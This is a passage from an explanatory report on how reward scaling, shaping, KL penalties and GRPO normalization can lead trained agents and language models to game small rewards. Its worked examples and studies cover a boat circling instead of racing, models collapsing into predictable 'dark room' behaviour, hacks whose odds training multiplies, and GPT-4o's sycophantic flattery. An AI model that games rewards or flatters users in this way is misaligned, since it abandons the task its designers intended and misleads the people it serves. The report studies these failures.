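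A much smaller constant can be enough. Suppose an agent needs at least 50 steps to reach a goal worth 10, the episode ends when it gets there, and the time limit is 1,000 steps. Without discounting, the agent gets 10 whether it arrives at step 50 or step 1,000. If every step also gives a reward of 0.001, arriving at step 50 yields 10.05 and arriving at step 1,000 yields 11, so the best policy is to wait until the last step. Discounting counters this by reducing the value of a delayed goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting is better only if the constant is above about 0.1.

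Programs that learn by imitation have run into this problem in practice. In a method called GAIL, an agent earns reward when its behaviour resembles a demonstrator's, and the programmer can choose a formula that makes this reward always positive or always negative. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports that with positive rewards the agents failed to learn the task in every environment, and their episodes always ran to the time limit. Finishing earlier would have stopped them from collecting more reward. Negative rewards worked better where completing the task was the only way to end an episode. Where there were other ways to end it, agents with negative rewards stopped sooner but succeeded less often than agents whose rewards could be positive or negative.

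A designer may not know that the constant is there if the system learns its reward function from people's choices between pieces of behaviour, because such choices can leave the zero point open. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that the learned function it studies fits the choices equally well after a constant is added, but the constant can change whether ending the episode is desirable. One remedy it describes is to treat a finished episode as continuing forever at zero reward. This fixes the zero point because the agent then always compares another step of work with a step that gives zero reward.

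### A loop that beats the finish line

Relative weight matters to a maximizer, but it matters as a step. Imagine a boat that can finish a race in 50 steps for a prize of 10, or circle through a target that pays r every 10 steps, forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, the prize is worth

10 × 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 6.05

at the start. The loop is worth

r × (0.99¹⁰ + 0.99²⁰ + 0.99³⁰ + …) ≈ 9.46r

The two are equal when r is about 0.64.

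| Reward per loop, r | Return from finishing | Return from looping | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 6.05 | 0.95 | Finish |
| 0.63 | 6.05 | 5.96 | Finish |
| 0.65 | 6.05 | 6.15 | Loop |
| 6.50 | 6.05 | 61.48 | Loop |

The boat still finishes every race when the target's value rises more than sixfold, from 0.10 to 0.63. When the value rises from 0.63 to 0.65, the boat stops finishing altogether. A further tenfold increase changes nothing because the boat is already looping all the time. If the designer multiplies both the prize and the target's value by 100, the switch comes at 64 instead of 0.64 because their relative weight is the same.

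One might expect a clever boat to loop a few times and then collect the prize as well. It doesn't, because one loop brings it back to where it started. Putting off the finish by 10 steps costs about 0.58 in discounted prize money, and the loop earns 0.90r, so one loop is worthwhile when r is above 0.64. The same comparison then comes up again with the same answer, and the boat puts off the finish forever. (If the race had a time limit, it could loop until just before the end and then finish.)

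The boat gains almost nothing when it switches to looping. As r rises from 0.63 to 0.65, its return rises only from 6.05 to 6.15, but it goes from finishing every race to finishing none. The size of the agent's gain is therefore a poor guide to how much the designer loses.

The target value at which the agent switches from finishing to looping depends on the discount factor. At 0.999, future loops count for more, so a target worth about 0.096 is enough. At 0.9 the threshold is also about 0.096, but because such a short-sighted agent hardly values a prize 50 steps away. No discount factor puts the threshold above 0.82, so on this course a target worth a twelfth of the prize would keep any maximizer from finishing.

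### The boat and the bicycle

The racing boat mentioned at the start of the report was in a computer game called CoastRunners. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei wrote for OpenAI that the boat found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each turn so that the targets had just reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20% more than human players on average, and more than it could have scored by completing the course normally.

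The loop example explains why circling could win, but it doesn't match CoastRunners exactly. OpenAI used the game's own score as the reward, and the game did not directly reward progress round the course. The choice was between targets in the lagoon and targets along the route, with no separate prize for finishing. Krakovna and colleagues, in their post for DeepMind (2020), describe the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy from racing to circling, which fits what the designers wanted better than the reward they used. The points were the whole reward, although CoastRunners is often presented as a case of a minor bonus.

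Clark and Amodei thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have kept the boat from circling. In the loop example, a small penalty is enough only if r is just above the switch point. If each loop gives a reward of 0.65, a penalty of 0.02 per loop makes the boat race again, but if each loop gives 5, the penalty must be more than 4.36.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to keep a bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning reward on half of each circle and no penalty on the other half.

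Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduce the bicycle problem to four positions in a row, followed by a goal. Each move between neighbouring positions, in either direction, has a reward of −1, and the last move, into the goal, has a reward of 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each forward move between positions. A forward move now earns 2 and a backward move loses 1, so each round trip earns 1. A direct ride from the first position to the goal earns 106, but without discounting or a time limit, the bicycle can always earn more by making another round trip.

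In this version, any bonus above 2 makes circling the best policy. Raising the prize from 100 to a million doesn't help, because enough round trips will always add up to more. With a discount factor of 0.99, the prize does matter, and circling is the best policy only if the bonus is above about 4.02. A bonus of 3 would then be harmless. Whether a bonus is safe therefore depends on more than its size.

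Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a slightly different bicycle example, in which the agent earns extra reward for staying balanced and may ride in circles because turning towards the goal risks a fall. They also describe a hypothetical robot footballer that gets a bonus for reaching the ball and earns more by touching it than by scoring. The slides suggest that a designer could balance the sizes of the rewards, but call this "tricky in practice". One reason, shown by the loop example, is that the safe size depends on how far away the goal is, how long a loop takes and how much the agent discounts the future, and the designer may not know the loop exists.

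### Which bonuses are safe at any size

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how a designer can make bonuses safe without knowing any of this. Their theorem covers the hillside rule from the opening section, F = γφ(s′) − φ(s), where φ is the height of a position. A bonus of this form never changes which policies are best.

To see why, add up the bonuses along any path, discounting as usual:

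[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + γ²[γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)] + …

The +γφ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γφ(s₁) from the second, and the +γ²φ(s₂) from the second cancels with a matching term from the third. Everything cancels except −φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. All policies start in that state, so they all lose the same amount.

In Klassen's example, the designer can give the four positions heights of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal a height of 9. A move forward still earns a bonus of 3, but a move back now carries an extra penalty of 3. A round trip therefore loses 2 in total, so the agent no longer gains by circling, even though the bonus is as large as before.

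The bonus shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so the whole ranking of policies stays the same, not only the top. Klassen notes that nearly optimal policies therefore remain nearly optimal, which is useful for imperfect agents. An agent that falls one point short of the maximum with the bonus also falls one point short without it. This makes the guarantee more relevant to real training.

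Ng and colleagues also showed that a bonus of any other form can change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. Such a bonus can still be harmless. In the race, a target worth 0.10 per loop breaks the rule, but the boat still finishes. The same bonus could fail on another course, while a bonus that follows the rule is safe on every course.

Episodes that end are an exception. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains that if an episode stops after n steps, nothing cancels the term γⁿφ(sₙ). Suppose an episode can end at a finish that gives a reward of 5 and has height 0, or in a dead end that gives no reward and has height 9. Without discounting, the dead end scores 4 points more than the finish. Setting the height of every final position to zero removes the problem. Klassen's goal can keep its height of 9 only because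 every completed ride ends there. The 2023 paper nevertheless discusses giving up the guarantee of an identical policy, because bonuses that leave the return intact encourage the agent less persistently to explore in the right direction.

The size of φ cannot change the best policy, but it can change how the agent learns. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with these bonuses makes the same updates as an agent without them that starts with different estimates of how good each action is. The bonuses therefore work like a first guess, which can speed up or slow down learning depending on how good it is, but which experience can correct. Ng and colleagues tried φ at full and half strength on a grid where the agent had to reach the opposite corner, and by their theorem the best route is the same in both cases.

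*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based bonuses made a humanoid robot learn only marginally faster than ordinary bonuses did. Their main advantage was that the results depended much less on the bonus size the designers chose, as the theorem would suggest.

### When departing from old habits has a cost

So far the agent has cared only about its return. Developers often train language models with an additional cost, the KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model. The reference is usually the same model before this stage of training. Training then maximizes

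E[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

Here π is the new policy, π_ref is the reference policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference. The KL term is the average of ln(π/π_ref) over the new policy's answers, and is zero when the two policies are identical.

Suppose a model answers a question either honestly or with a hack, and the hack earns 0.1 more. Let p be the new probability of the hack and p₀ its probability under the reference. Raising p slightly always brings the same gain, 0.1 per unit of probability. The cost of raising it further keeps growing. At the best value of p the two are equal:

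0.1 = β·[ln(p/p₀) − ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))]

Rearranging gives

p/(1 − p) = p₀/(1 − p₀) × exp(0.1/β)

So training multiplies the odds of the hack by exp(0.1/β). By the same reasoning, the best policy for any number of possible answers is proportional to π_ref × exp(r/β).

If the hack's probability starts at 1%, its odds are 1 to 99. At β = 0.1, training multiplies those odds by about 2.7, and the probability rises to 2.7%. At β = 0.01, training multiplies the odds by about 22,000, and the probability rises to 99.6%.

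| β | Odds multiplied by | Hack that starts at 1% | Hack that starts at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 0.0003% |
| 0.02 | 148 | 60% | 0.015% |
| 0.01 | 22,026 | 99.6% | 2.2% |
| 0.005 | 485 million | More than 99.99% | 99.8% |

In the formula, r and β appear only as a ratio, so the effect depends on the weight of the rewards relative to the penalty. Multiplying every reward by 10 while keeping β at 0.1 gives the same result as keeping the rewards and lowering β to 0.01. Either change raises the exploit rate from 2.7% to 99.6%, although the ranking of the answers by reward stays the same. Scale matters here because the penalty, like the fixed moral cost in the models of lying, does not grow with the rewards. If the designer multiplies both the rewards and β by 10, the exploit rate stays at 2.7%.

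The exploit rate also rises smoothly with the size of the edge, even though there is only one agent. It passes 50% when the edge is about 4.6 times β, and the rise approaches a sudden step as β approaches zero. The threshold rule in the race is the limiting case in which changing the policy carries no penalty.

Only the difference in total reward between answers matters. If the hack gets 0.1 more than the alternative on one reward but 0.2 less on another for being wrong, its total is 0.1 lower, and training makes it rarer.

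How common the hack was before training also matters, but less than one might expect. A hack that starts at one in a million is 10,000 times rarer than one that starts at 1%, yet it needs a reward advantage only three times as large to reach 50%. This comparison applies to the best policy, which real training may never reach. A model that would produce the hack once in a million answers may not produce it at all during training, in which case the reward cannot reinforce it.

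Agents with a built-in preference for randomness behave similarly. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives the formula for an agent that maximizes reward plus a bonus for keeping its actions varied. The probability of each action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the expected return after that action, including later bonuses for variety, and a higher β here means less randomness. Scaling up the rewards therefore makes the agent's choices less random. Bonuses that follow the hillside rule still don't change its behavior, because they lower Q by the same amount for every action available in a given position.

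### Thumbs-up and goblins

Developers of language models add up several rewards, so the relative weights matter in practice. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

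According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together reduced the influence of its main reward, which had kept sycophancy under control. It also says that the set of rewards and their relative weighting shape how a model behaves after training. The case supports the claim that relative weight matters, but it cannot show that a small weight was enough, because OpenAI did not publish any of the reward weights.

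A reward's influence depends on how much it varies between answers as well as on its weight. Suppose one answer scores 0.81 on the main reward and 0.2 on predicted thumbs-up, while a more flattering answer scores 0.80 and 0.9. If thumbs-up makes up just 5% of the total, the flattering answer gains 0.035 from it and loses less than 0.01 on the main reward, so it gets the higher total.

OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. One would expect this near a switching point. If flattery starts out 0.3 points behind and each of two changes adds 0.2, either change alone leaves it behind by 0.1, while both together put it ahead by 0.1. Testing each change separately would miss this. OpenAI also tested the combined update, and the standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users both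 looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway.

*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, who used to work at OpenAI and objects to the kind of reward rather than its weight. He calls it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI considers the signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Both can be right, because a reward may help identify bad answers and still favour flattery among the good ones. Its weight then determines which effect is larger.

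A habit that a neural network learns from a reward on one kind of prompt can carry over to others, because the network uses the same parameters for all prompts. The formula for the KL penalty leaves this out because it treats every prompt separately. OpenAI applied the "Nerdy" reward behind ChatGPT's talk of goblins only when the model had instructions to be nerdy. This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, a rate per response nearly 80 times that of its other responses. During training, however, mentions also increased without the Nerdy instructions, and by nearly the same proportion.

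OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. Some of the model's rewarded answers contained the creature words, and some of its answers became examples for later training, which made the words more natural to the next version. The KL formula shows how such a loop could amplify a small reward. Suppose a habit starts at 1% and has an edge of 0.1 at β = 0.1. One round of training raises it to only 2.7%. If the result becomes the new reference and the same reward applies again, the odds grow by the same factor in each round. The habit reaches 60% after five rounds and 99.6% after ten, the same result as one round with ten times the reward. These numbers are only illustrative, because OpenAI has not published the size of the reward or the number of rounds.

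OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI found many examples of creature words in the model's training data.

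## Training methods that magnify small reward differences

The calculations with the KL penalty assumed that training uses each reward at the size the designer chose. A common method for training language models rescales the rewards first. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, a model attempts the same task several times and the training program scores each attempt against the others. If N attempts earn the rewards r₁ to r_N, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of attempt i is

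Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε)

where

σ = √{[(r₁ − μ)² + … + (r_N − μ)²] / N}

and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This calculation is group normalization. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies both rᵢ − μ and σ by ten, so the advantages stay the same. In the example with the KL penalty, the same change raised the exploit rate from 2.7% to 99.6%. With group normalization it would have no effect.

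### A bonus of 0.01 in a group of four

Suppose a model attempts a task four times. Success earns 1, failure earns 0, and one failed attempt also earns a bonus of 0.01, perhaps for tidy formatting. The table compares this bonus with a bonus of 1, and then with the case where two of the other attempts succeed.

| Rewards | μ | σ | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0, 0, 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0043 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
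| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0.01, 0 | 0.5025 | 0.4975 | +1.00, +1.00, −0.99, −1.01 |

When all four attempts fail, their rewards differ only by the bonus, so dividing by σ makes a bonus of 0.01 count as much as a bonus of 1. The gap between a failed attempt with the bonus and one without it is then 2.31 (first row). If two attempts succeed, σ is large and the bonus has little effect. The gap is 0.02 (last row), about 115 times smaller.

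The designer set the bonus at a hundredth of a success, but its weight in training depends on how the other attempts turn out. A model that solves a task 10% of the time fails all four attempts in 66% of groups, compared with 6% at a success rate of 50%, so the bonus has the most influence on the hardest tasks. The magnification stops only when the bonus is about as small as ε. With ε at one millionth, a bonus of 0.0001 still gives an advantage of +1.69, while a bonus of one billionth gives less than 0.001.

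Group normalization can even reverse which behaviour training favours. Suppose half of a model's attempts take an honest approach, which earns a reward of 1 with 5% probability and 0 otherwise. The other half take a gaming approach, which never solves the task but always earns a bonus of 0.01. The honest approach earns five times as much on average, so training that only subtracts the mean favours it, but also dividing by σ makes training favour the gaming approach. About 90% of groups contain no success, and in most of these the bonus gives gaming attempts a large positive advantage, which the rare successes do not offset.

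In this example, the honest approach has to succeed about 39% of the time before training favours it, compared with 1% if training only subtracts the mean. If 90% of the attempts already take the gaming approach, the 39% rises to about 48%, because fewer groups then contain a success. Cutting the bonus to 0.0001 hardly changes the 39% or the 48%.

### A reward for predicting what comes next

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, found a similar reversal when training real models. The study lists 74 training runs, three unfinished, and Wang recorded predictions in a public file before the runs they concerned ended. Most runs used ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks in which a player has up to 50 moves. Success earned 10 points, failure earned none, and an invalid move subtracted 0.1.

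Wang added a small reward for predicting the next observation, a common remedy when successes are too rare to learn from. At each step the model predicted features such as its location and which objects it would see, and a program gave the prediction a score Φ between 0 and 1. The reward was the change in this score since the last step:

r = λ(Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁)

Rises and falls in Φ cancel over an episode, so with the coefficient λ at 0.1, the total bonus cannot exceed 0.1, or 1% of the reward for success. The bonus resembles a potential-based one, but the guarantee that such bonuses cannot change the best policy does not apply here, because Φ depends on the model's own predictions as well as on its situation in the game.

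By the end of training, a model with 4 billion parameters solved 49.5% of the tasks without the prediction reward and 1.0% with it. A repeat with a different random seed ended at 0%, as did models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. Meanwhile, their prediction accuracy rose to 100%.

The models had made their surroundings predictable. When Wang replayed a collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter model, it visited an average of 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for a healthy model of the same size, and it repeated its previous action 93% of the time. Only 0.5% of its moves were invalid, compared with 17.3% for the healthy model. Judged only by the validity of its moves and the accuracy of its predictions, it would have looked like the better model. The title refers to the "dark room" problem, an old puzzle about why a creature that wants to avoid surprises doesn't just sit in the dark.

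Lowering the coefficient did not help:

| Coefficient λ | Largest possible total per episode | Size of the magnified advantages | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | ±7.3 | 1.0% |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | ±9.1 | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | ±7.2 | 1.0% |

These advantages are larger than the 1.73 in the example because the training program pooled the steps of all four attempts, up to 200 steps in total. In a group of 200, one unusual value can have an advantage of up to about 14.

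A model that solves half of the tasks earns about 5 points per episode from successes, while one that only predicts well earns at most 0.1, or 0.01 at the lowest coefficient. A reward maximizer would not give up the larger reward for the smaller one, as these models did, so the collapse comes from the training method and would not follow from the rewards alone.

### What stopped the collapse

Wang repeated the 4-billion-parameter run, still subtracting the group's mean but no longer dividing by σ. The model then solved 51.6% of the tasks, about as many as without the prediction reward. Leaving out both the division and the prediction reward gave 52.6%. The prediction reward therefore neither helped nor harmed performance when the division was removed.

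In another run, Wang kept the division but discarded every group in which all attempts failed. This also prevented the collapse, but success reached only 39.6%, perhaps because the program discarded between 23% and 77% of the data at each step. The two runs support Wang's account of a feedback loop. When all attempts in a group fail, the prediction reward determines the advantages, and the model moves towards familiar places. It then succeeds less often, so more groups have no successes. In a run with eight attempts per group, the share of such groups rose from 50–60% to 100%.

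Removing the division after the collapse did not help. When Wang restarted a collapsed model without it, the model still solved nothing after 50 more steps, because training had no successes to reinforce. Phasing out the prediction reward early, while the model was still improving, prevented the collapse, and that run ended at 40.1%.

Results from other training methods suggest the same cause. With the same prediction reward, three methods that do not divide by a group's own standard deviation avoided the collapse, ending at 37.5%, 40.6% and 48.4%. A fourth method, which formed the groups differently but kept the division, fell to 0%. Each result comes from a single run.

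A small extra reward can sharply reduce task success even when the attempts in a group do not all fail. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the score can take any value from 0 to 1, so groups rarely consist entirely of outright failures. The prediction reward still reduced success from 60.4% to 1.0% in a version with 1,000 products, and removing the division restored it to 59.4%. The effect depends on whether the task scores within a group vary less than the extra reward does.

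### How well the algebra fits the experiment

Wang proves that the coefficient cancels out under a certain condition. In a group where every attempt fails, write the reward of attempt i as

Rᵢ = C + λsᵢ − pᵢ

Here C is the same for all attempts, sᵢ is the attempt's total change in prediction score, and pᵢ is its total penalty for invalid moves. If the prediction rewards vary much more than the penalties do, and λσ_s is also much larger than ε, the advantage approaches

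Aᵢ ≈ (sᵢ − s̄) / σ_s

where s̄ and σ_s are the mean and standard deviation of sᵢ. The coefficient λ has disappeared, so reducing it changes nothing until the condition fails.

The condition may well have failed in the run with the smallest coefficient, λ = 0.01, where the standard deviation of the prediction reward cannot exceed 0.01. If 17.3% of moves are invalid, as in the healthy 1.7-billion-parameter model, the penalties alone have a standard deviation of about 0.038 per step. The run used a larger model, which may have made fewer invalid moves, and most models make fewer as they learn. But early in training the penalties probably varied more than the prediction reward.

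Wang acknowledges that the results at the three coefficients don't show which term dominated, because the advantages would also hardly depend on λ if the penalties did. Wang did not record how much each term varied. Wang attributes the collapse to the prediction reward because models with the same penalty and the same division never collapsed without it. This is a good argument that the prediction reward was necessary for the collapse, but the formula may not describe how that reward came to dominate at the lowest coefficient.

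The theory also failed to predict the order in which the models collapsed. Wang expected the smallest model to collapse first and the largest last. The smallest reached zero success first, at step 30, but the largest followed at step 65, before the middle one at step 85. Wang ran only one trial for most of the settings that test the explanation, and all the settings used Qwen3 models, one prediction-reward design and a quarter of the usual amount of training. The division is also not the only cause of such a collapse. When Wang taught the predictions by imitation instead of rewarding them, two of three runs with the 8-billion-parameter model also ended at zero success.

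### When every answer is correct

Groups in which every attempt succeeds have the same problem. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ViRA*, train models that answer questions about very large photographs by zooming in on details. A designer might charge such a model a small cost c for each unnecessary zoom. If all N answers are correct and one of them used an extra zoom, that answer's reward is c(N − 1)/N below the mean, and the standard deviation is c√(N − 1)/N. Dividing one by the other gives an advantage of

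−√(N − 1)

whatever the size of c. With 12 attempts this is −3.32. In a group where half of the answers are wrong, each wrong answer has an advantage of only −1. Training therefore discourages a correct answer with one zoom too many about three times as strongly as it discourages a wrong answer.

When every answer in a group is correct, efficiency may be the only thing left to learn. That justifies some penalty for the extra zoom, but not one larger than the penalty for a wrong answer. These all-correct groups become common as a model improves. A model that answers 95% of questions correctly gets all 12 attempts right 54% of the time.

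This result comes from a proof, and Lin and colleagues did not test it in training because their reward did not penalize zooming. They divide all the advantages in a batch by a single number instead of dividing each group's advantages by that group's standard deviation, so the effect of a small penalty stays small compared with that of a wrong answer elsewhere in the batch.

Because group normalization uses a separate standard deviation for each group, it also erases differences in reward size between tasks. If a designer gives 10 points for each correct answer to a medical question and 1 point for each correct answer to a trivia question, the extra 9 points have no effect on training.

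### Two attempts make a ranking

With two attempts per task, the size of the reward difference has no effect. The mean lies halfway between the two rewards and σ is half the gap, so the better attempt always has an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, whether they earned 0.501 and 0.500 or 100 and 0. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that dividing by σ keeps only the sign of the difference. This makes training a pure ranking, like the screens that showed French students who among them had decoded the most.

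The tournament in their title is a separate effect, caused by subtracting the mean. It appears when the reward for one attempt depends on the others, as with a bonus for giving a different answer from the rest. An ideal update would count an attempt's effect on the others' rewards in full, but in a group of K attempts, GRPO gives that effect a weight of −1/(K − 1). With two attempts the weight is −1, so an attempt that lowers the other's reward by one point gains as much credit as if it had raised its own reward by one point. In the French experiment, participants had a similar reason to sabotage the person ranked above them.

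A large reward can therefore have no effect. If two attempts each earn a bonus when their answers differ, the bonuses are equal and cancel when the program compares the attempts, so even a large bonus doesn't train the model to vary its answers. With four attempts, the bonus has a third of its proper weight in training, and with eight it has three sevenths.

Gao and colleagues tested this with survey questions. A 9-billion-parameter model had to answer as a randomly chosen adult from a given country, so that its answers would reproduce the spread of opinion there. With two attempts per question, GRPO trained it to give the majority answer nearly every time, and its squared error rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. An update that correctly counted each attempt's effect on the other reduced the error to 0.08. Those GRPO runs did not divide by σ, and adding the division left the error about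 the same, at 0.51.

Increasing a reward can even produce less of what it rewards. In a second experiment, the reward for an open-ended answer was

r = q(1 + λd)

where q is the answer's quality, d is how much it differs from the other answer, and λ is now the weight on diversity. With two attempts, the advantage of the first is

A₁ = ½(q₁ − q₂)(1 + λd)

The diversity term only multiplies the difference in quality, so a larger λ pushes the model more strongly towards the single best answer. As the researchers raised λ from 0.25 to 2, the average distance between the two answers late in training fell from 0.193 to 0.147.

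### The case for dividing

Dividing by the standard deviation can also improve training. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, interpret the division as choosing a suitable step size for each question. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p and earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the standard deviation is √[p(1 − p)]. This is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and 0.14 at p = 0.02, so the division doubles the update in the first case and multiplies it by about seven in the second.

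Larger updates are risky where the slope of the objective changes quickly, because the program may overshoot. Ge and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that this rate of change, called the curvature, is at most a constant times p(1 − p) for each question. Questions with a small standard deviation therefore allow larger steps. The proof assumes that each question has exactly one correct answer. Their comparison of convergence speeds also assumes that learning one question does not interfere with learning another, but in real training, updates for different questions became more entangled over time.

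The experiments partly support the theory. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model and school mathematics problems, dividing by each question's standard deviation raised accuracy during training by about 3 percentage points on easier problems and 7 on harder ones. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it helped in a single run on a harder set of problems, but made no clear difference across three runs on a set the model could already mostly solve.

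Lin and colleagues also compared training that used a separate standard deviation for each group with training that used one scale for the whole batch. Separate scaling did better on their own tests of whether a model had really looked at the photograph, raising the share of question sets solved from 41.2% to 50.2% at one image resolution. But it did slightly worse on most general tests of image understanding. The models that did better on the photograph tests also zoomed more often, which may explain part of their lead.

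This is consistent with Wang's results, because these studies gave full reward for a correct answer and none for a wrong one. If all attempts fail, their rewards and advantages are all 0, so there are no differences to magnify. With all-or-nothing rewards, the standard deviation measures how uncertain success is. Once the designer adds a formatting bonus or a prediction reward, the standard deviation can measure variation that has little to do with success.

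Rewards that give nearly every answer a slightly different score are riskier. Suppose a scoring model rates four equally good answers at 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.69, and the differences are only noise. Group normalization gives the first answer an advantage of +1.41 and the last one −1.41. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, removed the division by the standard deviation because it "amplifies the noise in dense rewards". Their models scored higher than models trained with GRPO, but the researchers also changed the reward, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing the division.

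Wang tested noise more directly by replacing the prediction reward with random numbers that varied by the same amount. The model solved 23.4% of the tasks, less than half as many as without any extra reward, but it did not collapse. It could not exploit the random numbers because it could not learn to control them. Magnified noise was therefore enough to make the model worse, but only a reward that the model could influence led it into the dark room. Wang did not test the random numbers without the division, so they might have done some harm anyway.

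### Clipped scores in Atari games

Researchers were rescaling rewards before GRPO. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents to play dozens of Atari games with very different score scales. To use the same settings for every game, they replaced each positive reward with +1 and each negative reward with −1, a method called reward clipping. They warned that an agent could then no longer distinguish large rewards from small ones.

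In Ms. Pac-Man, for instance, a pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost at least 200, but after clipping each is worth 1. An agent trained this way gains little by chasing ghosts when pellets are easier to get. Clipping changes the relative weights the same way on every attempt, so a designer can work out its effect in advance. Under group normalization, the weight of a bonus changes from one group to the next, and the designer may not notice.

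### Rescaling in brains

Animals and people also seem to judge rewards relative to what is on offer. In *Adaptive Coding of Reward Value by Dopamine Neurons*, Tobler, Fiorillo and Schultz (2005) recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys that were learning to expect drops of liquid. These brain cells respond when a reward is better or worse than expected. A picture indicated which two amounts were possible. The cells distinguished the larger amount from the smaller about equally well whether the two were close together or far apart, so their sensitivity had adjusted to the range.

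The human evidence comes from choices rather than from recordings of single cells. Bavard, Palminteri and colleagues studied it in *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning at the cost of irrational preferences* (2018) and *Two sides of the same coin* (2021). Participants learned by trial and error which of two symbols paid better, for some pairs with small payoffs and for others with payoffs ten times as large. The researchers then rearranged the pairs. A simple version of the rescaling they describe is

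v = (r − r_min) / (r_max − r_min)

where r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest rewards in the original pair. In the 2021 study, one symbol gave a 75% chance of 1 point and had been the better of its pair. Another gave a 25% chance of 10 points and had been the worse of its pair. The second is worth 2.5 points on average and the first only 0.75, but after rescaling they are worth 0.25 and 0.75. When participants had to choose between these two symbols, they picked the more valuable one less than half of the time on average.

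As in group normalization, a small payoff had a large effect because people had learned about it alongside other small payoffs. The similarity is limited, because participants learned the range of a pair over many trials and carried the rescaled values into later choices. GRPO calculates a new standard deviation for every group and then discards it, and it rescales the size of a training update rather than a stored value. The human rescaling also seems to be partial and was stronger when the task was easier, whereas GRPO always applies its formula in full.

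These tasks also gave people no opportunity to cheat, so they cannot show that rescaling makes anyone game a small reward. Rescaling may still help explain why participants in the Rennes experiment, who each saw only one range of payoffs, lied about as often for cents as for euros.

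## Telling a language model that more is at stake

After a language model has been trained, the only way to raise the stakes is to write something in the prompt, such as a promise of $1,000 or a threat of shutdown. A training reward follows an action and changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to text, whereas a promise precedes the action, leaves the weights unchanged, and is never paid. The model calculates the probabilities of its next words from the whole prompt, so the promise can affect its response only as part of that text.

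Telling a model that more is at stake may still affect its behavior. Models learn from text that people wrote, where a big prize or a threat often precedes extra effort or a broken rule. Training can also make a model more inclined to seek reward, which could make a promise of reward more effective.

### Promising a tip

Users of early chatbots believed that offering a tip improved the answers. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (Salinas and Morstatter, 2024) tested this on the model then behind ChatGPT and on three sizes of Llama 2. The models answered 11,000 questions from 11 sets, such as whether a sentence was grammatical or whether a tweet was sarcastic. The table gives the share of correct answers for ChatGPT and for the smallest and largest Llama models.

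| Sentence about a tip | ChatGPT | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Llama 2, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6% | 41.8% | 65.0% |
| No tip | 78.0% | 35.3% | 63.1% |
| $1 | 78.2% | 52.0% | 62.1% |
| $10 | 78.3% | 52.6% | 61.0% |
| $100 | 78.2% | 50.6% | 59.0% |
| $1,000 | 78.1% | 47.8% | 56.9% |

The size of the tip made almost no difference to ChatGPT. The smallest Llama did better with a tip than without one, but $1,000 helped less than $1, and the largest Llama did worse with each increase. Adding a single space to the prompt changed more than 500 of ChatGPT's answers, so adding a sentence about a tip could change some too, whatever it promised. These results therefore don't show that the models cared about money.

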